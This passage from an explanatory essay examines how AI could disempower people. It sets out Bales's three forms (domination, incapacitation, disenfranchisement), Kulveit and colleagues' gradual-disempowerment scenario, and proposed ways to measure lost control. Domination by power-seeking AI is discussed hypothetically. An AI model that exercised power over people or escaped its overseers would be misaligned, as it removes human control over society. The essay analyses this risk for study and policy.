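SCHUFA has all five of Aguirre's properties of control over the system. The bank has some, mostly in theory, and the applicant has hardly any. A narrow system can therefore be under meaningful human control while most of the people it affects have very little control over it. Aguirre's properties are well suited to assessing whether a machine has escaped its owners' control, but not whether those owners are accountable to anyone.

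A failure involving a superintelligent agent would be different, because SCHUFA would lose control too. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every company could keep control while ordinary people gradually lost it.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguished three forms of disempowerment, which Chin and colleagues summarise. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, AI systems undermine people's power to get things worth having. In *disenfranchisement*, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

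Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for all three. According to Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, many serious risks don't depend on artificial general intelligence, but loss of control does. That makes sense if loss of control means domination, because only something with goals and broad abilities could exercise power over people who resist. Chin and colleagues say people can already lose control through AI far below superintelligence. Their examples, flooded courts and journals, are cases of incapacitation, so the two claims don't conflict.

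Aguirre is mainly worried about domination. Drexler's services are a good answer to that worry, as are the shutdown switches and limited permissions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. None of these prevents disenfranchisement. If people approve whatever an AI adviser suggests because it is usually right, they can have a working off switch and still have little influence over where their society is going.

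Kulveit and colleagues combine all three in one story. People first lose their say over the economy and the state, then their ability to provide for themselves, and may finally live under a state that treats them as a nuisance. The early stages can happen without any AI that seeks power. The last stage looks much more like domination, though a government or company that uses AI might be the one dominating. If so, that institution would have gained control, and it would be misleading to say that nobody controls the society.

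The distinction also affects what people should do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many AI systems instead of one. It traces a path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford basic necessities. Most of the remedies on that path come after the AI has been built, such as managing how society adopts it and meeting people's needs. Someone who fears domination by a superintelligent agent will want to prevent the agent from being built, because later remedies depend on its cooperation.

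### Can anyone measure disempowerment?

Kulveit and colleagues propose several metrics but report no measurements. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, as well as how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. For culture, they suggest tracking the share of widely read or watched material created mainly by people. For politics, one metric they suggest is the complexity of new laws, since people can't easily influence laws they don't understand.

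Counting decisions could be very misleading. The AI in Google's data centres chooses settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a manager makes one decision a day about the plant, the AI makes more than 99% of the decisions, but the manager's decision may be whether the plant needs an AI at all. That is presumably why Kulveit and colleagues speak of *major* decisions. Somebody then has to judge which decisions are major, and the researchers say it is an unsolved research question how to tell helpful assistance from harmful replacement.

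Taking the AI away tests incapacitation more directly than counting AI decisions does, because it measures what people can still do by themselves. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials by Liu and co-authors (2026), in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On a test of fractions, they solved 57% of the problems without it, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant. The surprise of losing the assistant may explain part of the gap, and the trials don't show that anyone permanently forgot how to do fractions.

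The Swedish payments company Klarna accidentally ran a similar test. It reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it cut back on hiring. The assistant handled routine questions quickly, but service got worse in unusual cases, and the company started hiring people again. Klarna could reverse its decision because people still knew how to do the job. Reversing it would have been much harder a generation after the last human agent had retired.

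Disenfranchisement is harder to test, because people may keep every ability they had before and yet no longer affect the result. One sign would be whether parliaments still pass laws that most voters want but that cost the companies running AI a lot of money, and whether the companies obey them. If so, people have kept an important part of their control. If such laws repeatedly fail or change nothing, it would matter less whether an AI, a company or nobody in particular was responsible.
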